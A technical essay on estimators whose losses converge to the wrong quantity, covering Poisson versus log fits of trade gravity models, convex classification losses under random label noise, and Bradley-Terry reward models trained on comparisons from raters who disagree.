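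The log fit leaves out pairs with no trade, but this doesn't explain the gap, since refitting the Poisson model to the same 9,613 pairs changed the distance coefficient only from −0.784 to −0.776. Pairs with no trade mostly have fitted means near zero, so their residuals are tiny and they hardly affect the Poisson fit. The remaining explanation is that the two losses respond differently to uneven spread. The coefficients on GDP and distance differ in the direction that the derivation predicts if small and distant pairs have proportionally more erratic trade.

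Nobody knows the true elasticities, so the two fits' disagreement alone doesn't show which is closer to them. Economists largely prefer the Poisson fit, which Kwon, Yoon and Yotov (2025) describe as the leading estimator for trade gravity regressions.

### Zeros and the shape of the mean

The main criticism, made by Martin and Pham (2020) in *Estimating the gravity model when zero trade flows are frequent*, is that the 2006 simulations contained no zeros with an economic cause, although such zeros are common in the data. For instance, two countries may not trade because no firm could cover the fixed cost of entering the market.

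Santos Silva and Tenreyro concede part of this. They write in their 2021 review that in 2006 they did not know how to generate data with true zeros and an exponential mean. They later found a way, and in *Further simulation evidence on the performance of the Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood estimator* (2011) they report that the Poisson fit generally behaves well even when a very large share of the sample is zero. They attribute other researchers' poor results to simulated data that had zeros but not an exponential mean.

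The reply is correct, but it depends entirely on the mean of exports over all pairs, including those that don't trade. Suppose the chance that a pair trades is 50% without an agreement and 90% with one. Among pairs that trade, let the agreement multiply average exports by e, so β = 1. Over all pairs, it multiplies average exports by e × 0.9/0.5 = 4.89, and the Poisson slope converges to ln 4.89 = 1.59. This limit correctly measures the agreement's total effect on average exports, but it is the wrong answer for someone who wants β. If the chance of trading varies with a continuous regressor such as distance, the overall mean is usually not exponential, and the Poisson limit may not match either quantity.

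Another objection is that the variance of trade flows is not proportional to their mean. Martínez-Zarzoso, Nowak-Lehmann D. and Vollmer found that the data rejected proportionality in most of their tests on three trade data sets. The 1984 theorem implies that a lack of proportionality affects the precision of the Poisson estimate but not its limit. They also found that least-squares methods forecast better out of sample. This objection is more practical, but the ranking of forecasts depends on the loss used to score them, as Gneiting's asset-price example showed. Scoring by squared error in logs favours the log fit even if the user wants the mean.

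Some critics recommend count models that allow the variance to exceed the mean. Santos Silva and Tenreyro answer that comparing the variance with the mean is meaningless for trade, because the result depends on the units. Measuring exports in dollars instead of thousands of dollars multiplies the mean by a thousand and the variance by a million. This change of units alters the estimates from those count models but leaves the Poisson slope the same.

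### The closest wrong distribution

The log fit is itself a maximum-likelihood fit, under the assumption that ln y is normal with constant variance. A general theorem gives the limit of such a fit when the assumption is false. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a model density p(·; θ) is from the density g that generates the data:

D(θ) = E[ln g(Z) − ln p(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from g.

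D is never negative, and it is zero only if the two densities agree. Since ln g(Z) does not involve θ, minimising D is the same as minimising the expected value of −ln p(Z; θ), which is the population risk of maximum likelihood. Peter Huber proved in 1967 that, under regularity conditions, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the minimiser of this risk and is approximately normal around it, even if no θ reproduces g. In 1982, Halbert White developed the result for misspecified models and identified the limit as the parameter that minimises D.

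"Closest" refers to the whole distribution, not to the parameter of interest. In the trade-agreement example, the log-normal model with slope 0.7 has a divergence of 0.040 from the true distribution. With the slope fixed at its true value of 1 and the best intercept and variance, the divergence is 0.053. The wrong slope gives a better overall match because the model cannot represent a spread that differs between the groups.

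The theorem is of little use for the Poisson fit. A Poisson distribution gives zero probability to non-integer values, so its divergence from a continuous distribution of trade flows is infinite for every β. The expected loss is still finite and has its minimum at the true β, but this follows from the gradient calculation rather than from closeness of distributions.

Santos Silva and Winkelmann (2024), in *Misspecified exponential regressions*, study the case where the model for the mean is also wrong. They show that pseudo-likelihood fits then give the best exponential approximation to the true mean in weighted squared error. The normal, Poisson and gamma versions use different weights, so they no longer share a limit, and each limit depends on how the regressors are distributed. If the regressors are normal, the Poisson fit still gives the correct average rate at which the mean changes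 with each regressor. The proof uses the same identity for normal variables as Han's theorem.

### Narrow intervals around the wrong value

The approximate normality in Huber's theorem leads to standard errors that remain valid under misspecification. At the estimate θ̂, the average gradient over the sample is zero. Expanding it around the limit θ† gives

θ̂ − θ† ≈ −A⁻¹ḡ,

where A is the Hessian of the population risk at θ† and ḡ is the average gradient there. If B is the covariance matrix of the gradient for one observation, then ḡ has covariance B/n, and θ̂ has approximate covariance

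A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n.

Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because B sits between the two inverses. If the likelihood is correct, A = B and it reduces to A⁻¹/n, the textbook variance. If the likelihood is wrong, the two variances can differ considerably. In a Poisson fit, changing the unit from thousands of dollars to dollars divides the textbook standard error by about 32, although the data contain the same information. The sandwich standard error does not change.

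For the slope of the log fit in the trade-agreement example, the textbook formula gives a standard error of 1.80/√n and the sandwich formula gives 2.35/√n. The textbook formula assumes that both groups have the same spread, so its nominal 95% interval contains the limit, 0.7, only about 87% of the time. The sandwich interval contains it about 95% of the time. But every quantity in the sandwich formula refers to θ†, and the formula corrects the interval's width without moving its centre.

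| Observations | Typical interval, log fit | Chance that it contains the true slope, 1 | Typical interval, Poisson fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 to 1.16 | 75% | 0.41 to 1.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 2% | 0.81 to 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.65 to 0.75 | Under 0.1% | 0.94 to 1.06 |

With 100 observations, the log fit's interval is wide enough that it usually contains the true value. More data narrows the interval around 0.7, so by 1,000 observations it almost never contains the true value. The log fit's interval is narrower than the Poisson interval at every sample size, so a user who chose the method with the smaller standard error would wrongly choose the log fit.

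The 1990 trade estimates show the same pattern. Without country constants, the 95% interval for the distance coefficient runs from −1.23 to −1.10 in the log fit and from −0.89 to −0.68 in the Poisson fit. The intervals don't overlap, so at least one excludes the true elasticity of average exports. Both assume that country pairs are independent. In their 2021 review, Santos Silva and Tenreyro regret not having allowed for correlated groups of observations and say the best way to do so needs more research.

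### What specification tests can miss

White's 1982 paper also proposed a test based on the two matrices in the sandwich. Since A = B under a correct likelihood, a large difference between their estimates is evidence of misspecification. The test cannot distinguish harmless misspecification from the kind that moves the limit. It would reject the Poisson likelihood for trade flows if the variance were wrong, even if the mean, and so the limit, were correct. It can also pass a fit that misses the user's target. In the waiting-time problem, half the squared error corresponds to a normal likelihood with variance 1. The curvature A is 1, and the gradient's variance B is also 1 because the waiting times have variance 1. The test therefore gives no evidence of misspecification, although the estimate converges to a value 0.307 above the median.

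A simpler test, also due to White, checks for uneven spread in the residuals. For the 1990 log fit without country constants, Santos Silva and Tenreyro obtained a statistic of 476.6 and a p-value of zero to the precision they report. Uneven spread does not bias the slope of an ordinary linear regression if the mean is right, so many users respond by switching to sandwich standard errors. That is not enough after a log transformation, because uneven spread can then bias the slope itself.

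RESET, a test that James Ramsey published in 1969, checks the shape of the fitted mean. The user adds the square of the fitted index as an extra regressor and tests whether its coefficient is zero. In the trade data, RESET rejected the log fit both with and without country constants (p < 0.001) but did not reject the Poisson fit (p = 0.11 with them and 0.33 without). This is the best evidence in the 2006 paper that the Poisson estimates are more trustworthy, but passing the test is weak evidence on its own. A tobit model, which treats zeros as values below a threshold, also passed without country constants (p = 0.20), though its distance coefficient was −1.16, close to the log fit's and far from the Poisson estimate of −0.78.

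RESET has no power in the derivation with variance a + bx, because the mean of ln y is exactly a straight line in x. The squared term's true coefficient is therefore zero, even though the slope is 0.7 instead of 1. RESET can also miss an omitted variable. Suppose y = exp(x + z)·η, where z equals 0.3x plus independent normal noise and η is independent of x and z, but the user observes only x. The mean of y given x is still exponential, with slope 1.3, so a Poisson fit passes RESET and converges to 1.3. In their review, Santos Silva and Tenreyro note that people often misread RESET as a test for omitted variables, and they advise against using it to choose between estimation methods.

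They had also tested directly whether the variance of y is proportional to the square of its mean, the condition under which the log fit was right in their simulations. When the variance was constant or equal to the mean, the test rejected this condition in every simulated sample. Under the most complicated variance pattern, where the log fit's two coefficients were off by 0.13 in opposite directions, the test rejected it in only 41% of samples.

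Another check is to pick a true parameter and an error distribution, simulate many data sets, refit the model to each and compare the average estimate with the true value. Unlike the tests above, this measures the displacement itself. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, the log fit would return about 0.7 from data generated with a slope of 1. But the result applies only to the simulated process. Someone who assumed equal spread, b = 0, would find that the log fit recovers the slope correctly and might then trust it on data with uneven spread. The dispute over zeros arose from the same limitation. In the 2006 simulations, the only zeros came from rounding, so the results could not show how the Poisson fit handles zeros with an economic cause.

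## A convex classification loss that misclassifies half of a separable data set

The trade economists wanted to estimate a specific number, the elasticity. A linear classifier gives each input x a score, the weighted sum w·x, and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its user often needs only weights that put every score on the correct side of zero, so any such weights count as the true parameter. Minimizing a strongly convex loss can fail to find such weights even when they exist.

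### Surrogate losses

The natural loss is the number of errors, but gradient descent can't minimise it. A small change in the weights usually changes no prediction, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the count isn't convex. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) points out that minimising the number of errors exactly is computationally intractable for many classes of functions. Practitioners therefore minimise an easier surrogate loss and hope that this leads to few errors.

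The usual surrogate losses are functions φ of the margin z = y·(w·x), where y is the label. The margin is positive when the prediction is correct.

| Surrogate | φ(z) | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−z) | AdaBoost |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−z)) | Logistic regression, LogitBoost |
| Hinge | max(1 − z, 0) | Support vector machines |
| Squared | ½(1 − z)² | Least squares |

With labels of ±1, the loss in the last row of the table equals ½(y − w·x)², the squared error of earlier sections. The margin is linear in w and every φ in the table is convex, so the average loss is convex in w. Squared loss is the only one of the four that rises again once the margin exceeds 1, so it penalises correct predictions that have large scores.

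### Squared loss on four points

Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, the journal version of Long and Servedio (2008), built a data set of four points, all with the label +1:

- a "large margin" point at (1, 0)
- a "puller" at (g, 5g)
- two "penalizers", both at (g, −g)

Here g is a small positive number. The weights (1, 0) classify every point correctly, with scores of 1, g, g and g. All weights with w₁ > 0 and w₂ between −w₁/5 and w₁ also classify every point correctly.

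Take g = 0.05 and minimise the average of half the squared error, with no noise in the labels. The gradient is zero when

1.0075w₁ + 0.0075w₂ = 1.15,
0.0075w₁ + 0.0675w₂ = 0.15.

The loss is minimised at (1.126, 2.097). These weights give the large-margin point a score of 1.126 and the puller 0.581, but they give the penalizers −0.049 and so misclassify half the data. The loss is strongly convex, with m = 0.017 and L = 0.252. Its average is 0.299 at the minimiser, compared with 0.338 at the weights (1, 0), which classify every point correctly.

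Gradient descent from (0, 0) with step size 1 goes as follows.

| Step | Weights | Average loss | Score of the penalizers | Points misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.288, 0.038) | 0.426 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 10 | (1.077, 0.335) | 0.325 | 0.037 | 0 |
| 45 | (1.134, 1.126) | 0.307 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| 46 | (1.133, 1.142) | 0.307 | −0.0004 | 2 |
| 100 | (1.129, 1.716) | 0.300 | −0.029 | 2 |
| 400 | (1.126, 2.095) | 0.299 | −0.048 | 2 |

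The classifier is perfect for 45 steps and wrong on half the data from then on, while the loss falls throughout.

The large-margin point keeps w₁ near 1, because a larger w₁ would push its score past 1 and raise its loss. With w₁ near 1, the other three points have scores of about 0.05, far below 1, where squared loss is smallest. Only a change in w₂ can still raise any of these scores. Increasing w₂ raises the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penalizer's, and there are only two penalizers, so the total loss falls. Solving the equations for general g shows that the minimiser misclassifies the penalizers exactly when g is below 1/12.

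An intercept would fix this example, since all four labels are +1 and a constant score of 1 fits them perfectly. It no longer helps if the data also contain the mirror image of each point, −x with the label −1. The best intercept is then zero by symmetry, and the minimiser is unchanged.

### What random flips do

Suppose each label flips independently with probability η, below one half. The expected label of every point falls from 1 to 1 − 2η. For squared loss, this multiplies the right-hand sides of the two equations by 1 − 2η and leaves the left-hand sides, which don't involve the labels, unchanged, so the minimiser is also multiplied by 1 − 2η. At η = 0.1 it is (0.901, 1.678), which misclassifies the same two points. The same scaling holds for any inputs, so such flips never change the classifier that squared loss converges to.

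The exponential and logistic losses behave in the opposite way. Both are what Long and Servedio call convex potentials, which are convex, continuously differentiable functions φ of the margin that never increase, have a negative slope at zero and tend to zero for large margins. Squared loss is not a convex potential because it rises beyond a margin of 1. Without noise, a convex potential can separate the four points. Large multiples of (1, 0) bring the average loss arbitrarily close to zero. Any misclassified point has a loss of at least φ(0), so an average loss below φ(0)/4 means that no point is misclassified.

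Long and Servedio proved that this guarantee fails when labels are flipped at random. For every flip rate strictly between 0 and ½ and every convex potential, there is a value of g for which the minimiser misclassifies two of the four points, which is no better than guessing.

A short argument shows why. Let h(s) be the slope of a point's expected loss when its score is s:

h(s) = (1 − η)φ′(s) − ηφ′(−s).

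Because φ is convex, h never decreases. It is negative at zero and becomes positive for large s, where the flipped copies of the point dominate. Write a for the penalizers' score and b for the puller's. Setting the gradient to zero gives

5h(b) = 2h(a) and h(w₁) = −2.4g·h(a).

Suppose a ≥ 0, so that the penalizers are not on the wrong side. Then h(a) is at least h(0), and the second equation makes h(w₁) at most 2.4g|h(0)|. For small g this is close to zero, which keeps w₁ below a bound that does not depend on g. Since a ≥ 0 also means w₂ ≤ w₁, the puller's score b is at most 6gw₁. For small g, b is therefore at most slightly above zero, and h(b) is at most slightly above h(0). But the first equation requires h(b) = 0.4h(a), which is at least 0.4h(0) and so well above h(0), because h(0) is negative. This is impossible when g is small enough, so a must be negative.

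For logistic loss with g = 0.05 and 10% flips, solving the equations numerically gives weights of (2.92, 3.54) and a penalizer score of −0.031. (Adding a small enough ridge penalty makes this risk strongly convex without changing which points the minimiser misclassifies.)

The data set in the theorem depends on the loss and the flip rate, so the same loss can still classify a given data set correctly when the flip rate is low enough. At g = 0.05, logistic loss classifies all four points correctly until the flip rate reaches about 7.4%. For it to misclassify any of them at a 1% flip rate, g has to be below about 0.0085.

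### A few expensive errors or many cheap ones

With 10% flips, one tenth of the copies of the large-margin point have the label −1. A large w₁ gives those copies a large negative margin, and a convex potential grows at least linearly as the margin becomes more negative. Giving the small points a score of 2.2 through w₁ alone would take w₁ = 44, and each flipped copy of the large-margin point would then have a logistic loss of 44. A penalizer with a score just below zero has an expected loss of about 0.7. The average loss is therefore lowest at weights that misclassify the penalizers, because this adds many small losses but avoids a few very large ones. The average logistic loss at these weights is 0.541, compared with 0.564 for the best multiple of (1, 0).

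Long and Servedio's theorem is about boosting, a family of algorithms that combine simple base classifiers by a weighted vote and adjust one weight per round. In the example, the base classifiers are the two coordinates. Stopping by step 45 in the gradient-descent table would have given a perfect classifier, but early stopping doesn't always prevent boosting from failing, because the data can be rotated so that the minimiser lies on a coordinate axis, and the booster then reaches it in the first round.

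Limiting the size of the weights does not always work either. For squared loss on the four points, a ridge penalty with λ above 0.0165 does work, because it turns the weights far enough towards the average input to classify every point correctly. Long and Servedio give a different data set on which a limit on |w₁| + |w₂| fixed in advance fails. It has slightly more copies of (2g, −g) than of (−g, 2g), all labelled +1. Equal positive weights classify every point correctly. But when g is small, the limit on the weights keeps all the scores near zero, where the loss is almost a straight line. Increasing the margin of a point that is already correct then lowers the loss about as much as correcting an error, so the minimiser puts all its weight on the first coordinate and misclassifies nearly half the data.

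A linear loss has this weakness without any limit on g. Van Rooyen and co-authors proposed the linear loss 1 − z, which is robust to random flips because it can go negative. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) examines its accuracy. With a ridge penalty, the loss is strongly convex and its minimiser is a multiple of the average of yx. Flips only shorten that average, and the minimiser classifies the four points correctly. But two points labelled +1 at (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −0.5) have the average (0.1, 0.25), which gives the second point a negative score, although the weights (1, 0) classify both correctly.

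The failure also occurs on larger data sets. Long and Servedio generated 100 data sets of 4,000 examples with 21 binary features, in the same proportions of large-margin points, pullers and penalizers, and flipped 10% of the labels. Before the flips, a majority vote of the features classified every example correctly. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss grows only linearly for errors. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) examined LogitBoost on this problem and found the same mechanism, in which the mislabelled large-margin examples and the pullers had large weights in the update and each penalizer had a small one.

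### Why calibration does not prevent this

Bartlett and colleagues had proved a theorem that seems to rule such failures out. Consider a single input x whose label is +1 with probability q, and choose its score s to minimise the expected surrogate loss

qφ(s) + (1 − q)φ(−s).

The surrogate is classification-calibrated if, for every q other than ½, the lowest attainable value is strictly higher when s is forced to have the wrong sign. This is Fisher consistency applied to one input at a time. A convex φ is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. All four surrogates in the table above qualify. Convexity alone is not enough. In one of their examples, φ is e^(−2z) for negative margins and e^(−z) for positive ones, and the kink at zero makes s = 0 the best score for every q between 1/3 and 2/3.

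For a calibrated surrogate, their theorem bounds the excess error rate θ, meaning the amount by which a classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible one. If the excess surrogate risk goes to zero, so does θ. For half the squared error the bound is

θ²/2 ≤ excess surrogate risk.

"Excess" here means relative to the best of all measurable functions, linear or not. On the four points without noise, the best function gives every point a score of 1 and has zero loss. The best linear function has a loss of 0.299, so the theorem guarantees only that its error rate is at most 77%, which is consistent with the actual rate of 50%. The bound would rule out an error on any of the four points only if the excess risk were below 1/32, or about 0.031, which no linear function achieves.

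Calibration applies to each input separately, and it leads to a good classifier if each input's score can be chosen independently. In a linear class, the scores depend on each other. With g = 0.05, the penalizers' score is always 0.06 times the large-margin point's score minus 0.2 times the puller's, so it is positive only if the puller's score is less than 0.3 times the large-margin point's. The linear class seems large enough if we count errors, because it contains a perfect classifier, but it contains nothing close to the best function under the surrogate loss. A policy class that is too small causes a related problem in Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training language models on people's choices between responses.

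Long and Servedio explained in 2010 why their result doesn't contradict the proofs that boosting is consistent. Those proofs typically assume that some linear combination of the base classifiers has a potential as low as any function's. If every function is allowed, an algorithm can keep the loss equally low on all errors by giving every point the same low confidence.

### The dispute over what to blame

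Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to the model class, linear separators, and conclude that "Losses or algorithms are neither to blame." They use the classical theory of losses for estimating class probabilities, extend Long and Servedio's negative result, and construct a new general booster that uses convex losses.

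On the four points, a decision tree can put each distinct point in its own leaf, with its own score. With 10% of the labels flipped, logistic loss gives every leaf a score of ln 9, or 2.197, and squared loss gives every leaf 0.8. Both classify everything correctly. The title of the 2010 paper is therefore too broad if read as a statement about convex losses with any model, though the theorem is explicitly about weighted votes, and Long and Servedio had already described how richer functions avoid the problem.

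The loss still contributes to the failure, because one can also keep the linear class and change the loss. BrownBoost, a boosting algorithm by Yoav Freund, still outputs a weighted vote but uses a nonconvex potential, which Long and Servedio's theorem does not cover. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) supports the claim in its title with experiments, which are weaker evidence than a theorem. The evidence that the linear class is workable under this kind of noise is stronger, because a polynomial-time algorithm exists for learning linear classifiers with two classes and random flips, as *Statistical Query Hardness of Multiclass Linear Classification with Random Classification Noise* (2025) notes. (Computational hardness results do apply when an adversary chooses the noise.) The boosters that Long and Servedio cite as provably tolerant of random flips don't separate the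 effect of the loss from that of the linear class, because they build branching programs and so drop both the convex potential and the linear vote.

Dividing each input by its length can also work. This doesn't change the decisions of any linear classifier, because it never changes the sign of a score. On the four points without noise, squared loss then converges to about (1.43, 0.37), which classifies all of them correctly. The failure in this example therefore depends on the combination of the loss, the linear class and the uneven lengths of the inputs. A user who can switch to decision trees has good reason to follow Mansour and colleagues' diagnosis, but one who needs a linear rule, perhaps because the weights have to be readable, has to change the loss or the data.

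### Cleaner labels

Cheng and Duchi (2025), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, study training on only an aggregate of several people's labels for each example, such as the majority vote. They give examples with linear classifiers in which fitting the individual labels necessarily fails but fitting the aggregated labels succeeds.

With g = 0.05 and a 10% label flip rate, logistic loss on the four points misclassifies the penalizers. If each point gets three independent labels and the majority decides, the flip rate drops to 2.8%. This is below the 7.4% at which misclassification begins, so the minimiser classifies all four points correctly. Majority voting does not help squared loss, which fails on this data set even when every label is right.

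Cheng and Duchi also show that a rich model class is not always enough for consistency. They consider ranking three or more items when each label records one comparison between two of them. The desired order sorts the items by a total. Item i's total is the sum, over every other item j, of the share of j's defeats that came from i. No surrogate that is convex in the scores and uses one comparison at a time is Fisher consistent for this order, even if the scores may be any function of the input. However, Cheng and Duchi prove that a procedure that aggregates comparisons is Fisher consistent. It uses at least as many independent comparisons per input as there are items, computes the totals from the observed frequencies, and fits them by squared loss, leaving out inputs for which some item never lost.

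## Reward models fitted to people who disagree

Language models are also commonly trained on comparisons between items. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual loss for the reward model has a single minimiser under mild conditions, but it assumes that all raters share one reward. When they don't, the minimiser can rank answers differently from the raters' average utility, where utility measures how good an answer is for a particular person.

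### The Bradley-Terry loss

In the Bradley-Terry model, each answer has a reward r, and answer a beats answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. The loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability of the observed result. This is the logistic loss from the previous section, log(1 + e^(−d)), where the margin d is now the winner's reward minus the loser's.

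The loss has second derivative σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), where d is the difference between two rewards. This is at most 1/4. As in logistic regression, strong convexity requires a bound, in this case on the differences between rewards. If no two rewards differ by more than 1, the second derivative is at least 0.196. For a maximum difference of 3 it is at least 0.045, and for 10 at least 0.000045.

The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same number to every reward leaves it unchanged. Fixing one reward, say at zero, rules out this shift. The comparisons must also link all the answers. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a data set that compares poems with poems and code with code but never poems with code. Raising the rewards of all the poems by the same amount then leaves the loss unchanged. If the rewards are bounded, one of them is fixed, and the comparisons link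 all the answers, the expected loss is strongly convex and smooth.

The minimiser is the true reward if the model is correct. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out what this assumes about raters: every answer has one true reward, each rater's judgement adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between a rater's biases for two answers follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, disagreement between raters is only noise around the true reward.

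### Two answers and two groups of raters

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B by 0.1 units of utility, while 40% prefer B by 1 unit. Each rater always picks the answer they prefer. Fix B's reward at zero and let d be A's reward. The population risk is

R(d) = 0.6 log(1 + e^(−d)) + 0.4 log(1 + e^d),

and its derivative is σ(d) − 0.6. The unique minimiser is d = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, so the fit puts A ahead. Gradient descent from zero with step size 4 gets to 0.400 in one step and 0.405 in two. But the average utility of A minus that of B is

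0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.34,

which puts B ahead.

More data from the same raters changes neither number. With 100 comparisons, there is about a 2% chance that B wins most of them and the fit puts B ahead. With 1,000 comparisons, that chance is below one in a hundred million. A test of fit would not help either, because the fitted model reproduces the 60% exactly.

Switching to absolute error would have recovered the median in the waiting-time problem, but no change of loss can recover the average utility here, because the data don't determine it. If the majority preferred A by 2 units instead of 0.1, average utility would favour A by 0.8, but every rater's choices would stay the same. The user needs different data. For example, if raters could report their utilities as numbers on a common scale, squared error would converge to the average.

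Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a more concrete example in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to give lower scores to answers that mention the grants, even though that information may determine whether the low-income minority can afford college.

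The example depends on raters who never choose the answer they like less. Real raters sometimes do, and more often when their preference is weak, so their inconsistency is evidence of how strongly they feel. Suppose each rater follows a personal Bradley-Terry model and picks A over B with probability σ(βv), where v is the rater's utility for A minus their utility for B. A larger β means more consistent choices.

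| β | Share choosing A | Fitted reward difference | Difference divided by β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.3% | −0.312 | −0.312 |
| 5 | 37.6% | −0.506 | −0.101 |
| 10 | 43.9% | −0.247 | −0.025 |
| 16.1 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| No errors | 60.0% | 0.405 | – |

At β = 1 the fit is close to the average utility difference of −0.34, because the logistic function is nearly linear over this range. The fit ranks A higher only when β exceeds 16.1, where the 60% group chooses A more than five times in six. So how often the fit gets the order wrong in practice depends on how consistent individual raters are, which cannot be measured from one choice per rater.

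### Why the fit ranks answers by Borda count

With more than two answers, the fit follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another answer drawn at random. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank the answers exactly by Borda count if every pair is equally likely to be compared and each answer can have its own reward.

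The proof sets the derivative of the risk with respect to each reward to zero. For answer a, this gives

average over c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = average over c of P(a beats c).

The right side is the Borda count of a. The left side is f(r(a)), where f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(c)) over all answers c. Counting each answer as tied with itself makes f the same function for every answer and doesn't change the Borda order. Since f increases with t, the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward.

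A ridge penalty adds a term to f that also increases with t, so it shrinks the rewards but preserves their order. Siththaranjan and colleagues use one because it makes the loss strongly convex even when the rewards are unbounded. In their appendix, they also describe the loss without a penalty as strictly convex, but it isn't, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the loss unchanged.

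*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation above to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players, and the ranking result, in nearly its present form, to a 2009 paper by Anderson and co-authors.

A three-answer example from the 2023 paper shows that the fit can also go against a majority.

| Answer | Utility for 60% of people | For 30% | For 10% | Average utility | Borda count | Fitted reward |
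|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Sixty percent of people prefer a to b, and a has more than twice b's average utility, but b has the higher reward because it beats c 90% of the time. The comparisons contain only the order of each person's utilities, so changing the 10 to 3.1 would leave the data the same, but a would then have the lowest average utility of the three.

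Each person's utility for an answer is the average utility for that answer plus a deviation. Borda count and average utility rank the answers in the same order if the deviations are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer, and if the difference between two deviations has some probability of falling close to zero on either side. Independent normal deviations with equal variance meet these conditions. The conditions fail when people disagree more about some answers than about others, as with a and c above.

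The fitted rewards also depend on how often people compare each pair. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) rewrites the expected loss as a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual choice probabilities and the model's, averaged over the pairs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies what this implies when no set of rewards reproduces the choices. In a Bradley-Terry model, the odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. In the example, these are 1.5 and 9, so the model requires odds of 13.5 for a over c, but the actual odds are 1.5. No set of rewards matches all three odds, so the fit is a compromise weighted towards the pairs that appear most often. If people compare a with b more than 1.5 times as often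 as each of the other pairs, the fitted reward of a rises above that of b, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Adding two paraphrases of b to the three answers lowers b's Borda count to 0.575, below a's 0.60. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. The user has to choose how to measure the distance between answers.

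Practical reward models compute every score from shared parameters, so they cannot set each answer's reward separately. As a result, a fitted model can rank two answers in the opposite order from the one every rater prefers. Halpern and colleagues show that, when rewards are linear in fixed features of the answer, this happens for some set of answers and raters under the Bradley-Terry loss and each of many other convex losses. The cause resembles that in Long and Servedio's four-point example, since the parameters that minimize the total loss can get an individual pair wrong. Training a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, also restricts which scores are possible.

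### A 2023 experiment with two criteria

Siththaranjan and colleagues first checked the theorem on artificial data in which the alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility equalled the number. At 0.8 and above, half the comparisons used a utility of twice the number and half used zero, so the average utility still equalled the number. The Borda count drops from 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8, and the fitted rewards closely followed it rather than the average utility.

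They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, as a reward model on comparisons of chatbot answers that Anthropic had collected. Raters had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts largely revealed which criterion applied, so the researchers used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to relabel a random half of the data by the other criterion. When GPT-3.5 applied the same criterion as the original rater, its label matched the rater's 63% of the time.

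The test used 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one.

| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful answer higher in 47 of the 187 pairs, while the harmlessness model did so in 7. Pooling the two criteria therefore produced a compromise that neither group of labels supports. We can't tell whether this compromise departs from average utility, because nobody measured the utilities of these answers.

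As a remedy, the paper proposes a model that gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels, 77% for harmlessness labels and 53% for the mixture. The lower share for the mixture indicated that something was missing from the mixed data. In another version, ranking answers by a very low quantile of the distribution instead of its mean cut the rate of preferring harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, while helpfulness accuracy stayed at 66.2%. A low quantile penalises answers on which the labels conflict, which helps against jailbreaks but would also penalise the answer that mentions Pell Grants.

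### What would identify the average

Even unlimited comparisons cannot identify average utility if each rater gives only one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two answers and two populations. In one population, half the people prefer B by 3 and half prefer A by 1. In the other, half prefer B by 1 and half prefer A by 3. B has the higher average utility in the first population and A in the second, but the choices split evenly in both. Halpern and colleagues extend the point to raters who make errors. Two populations can have the same choice probabilities but different average utilities, unless the chance of choosing an answer is a linear function of the utility difference.

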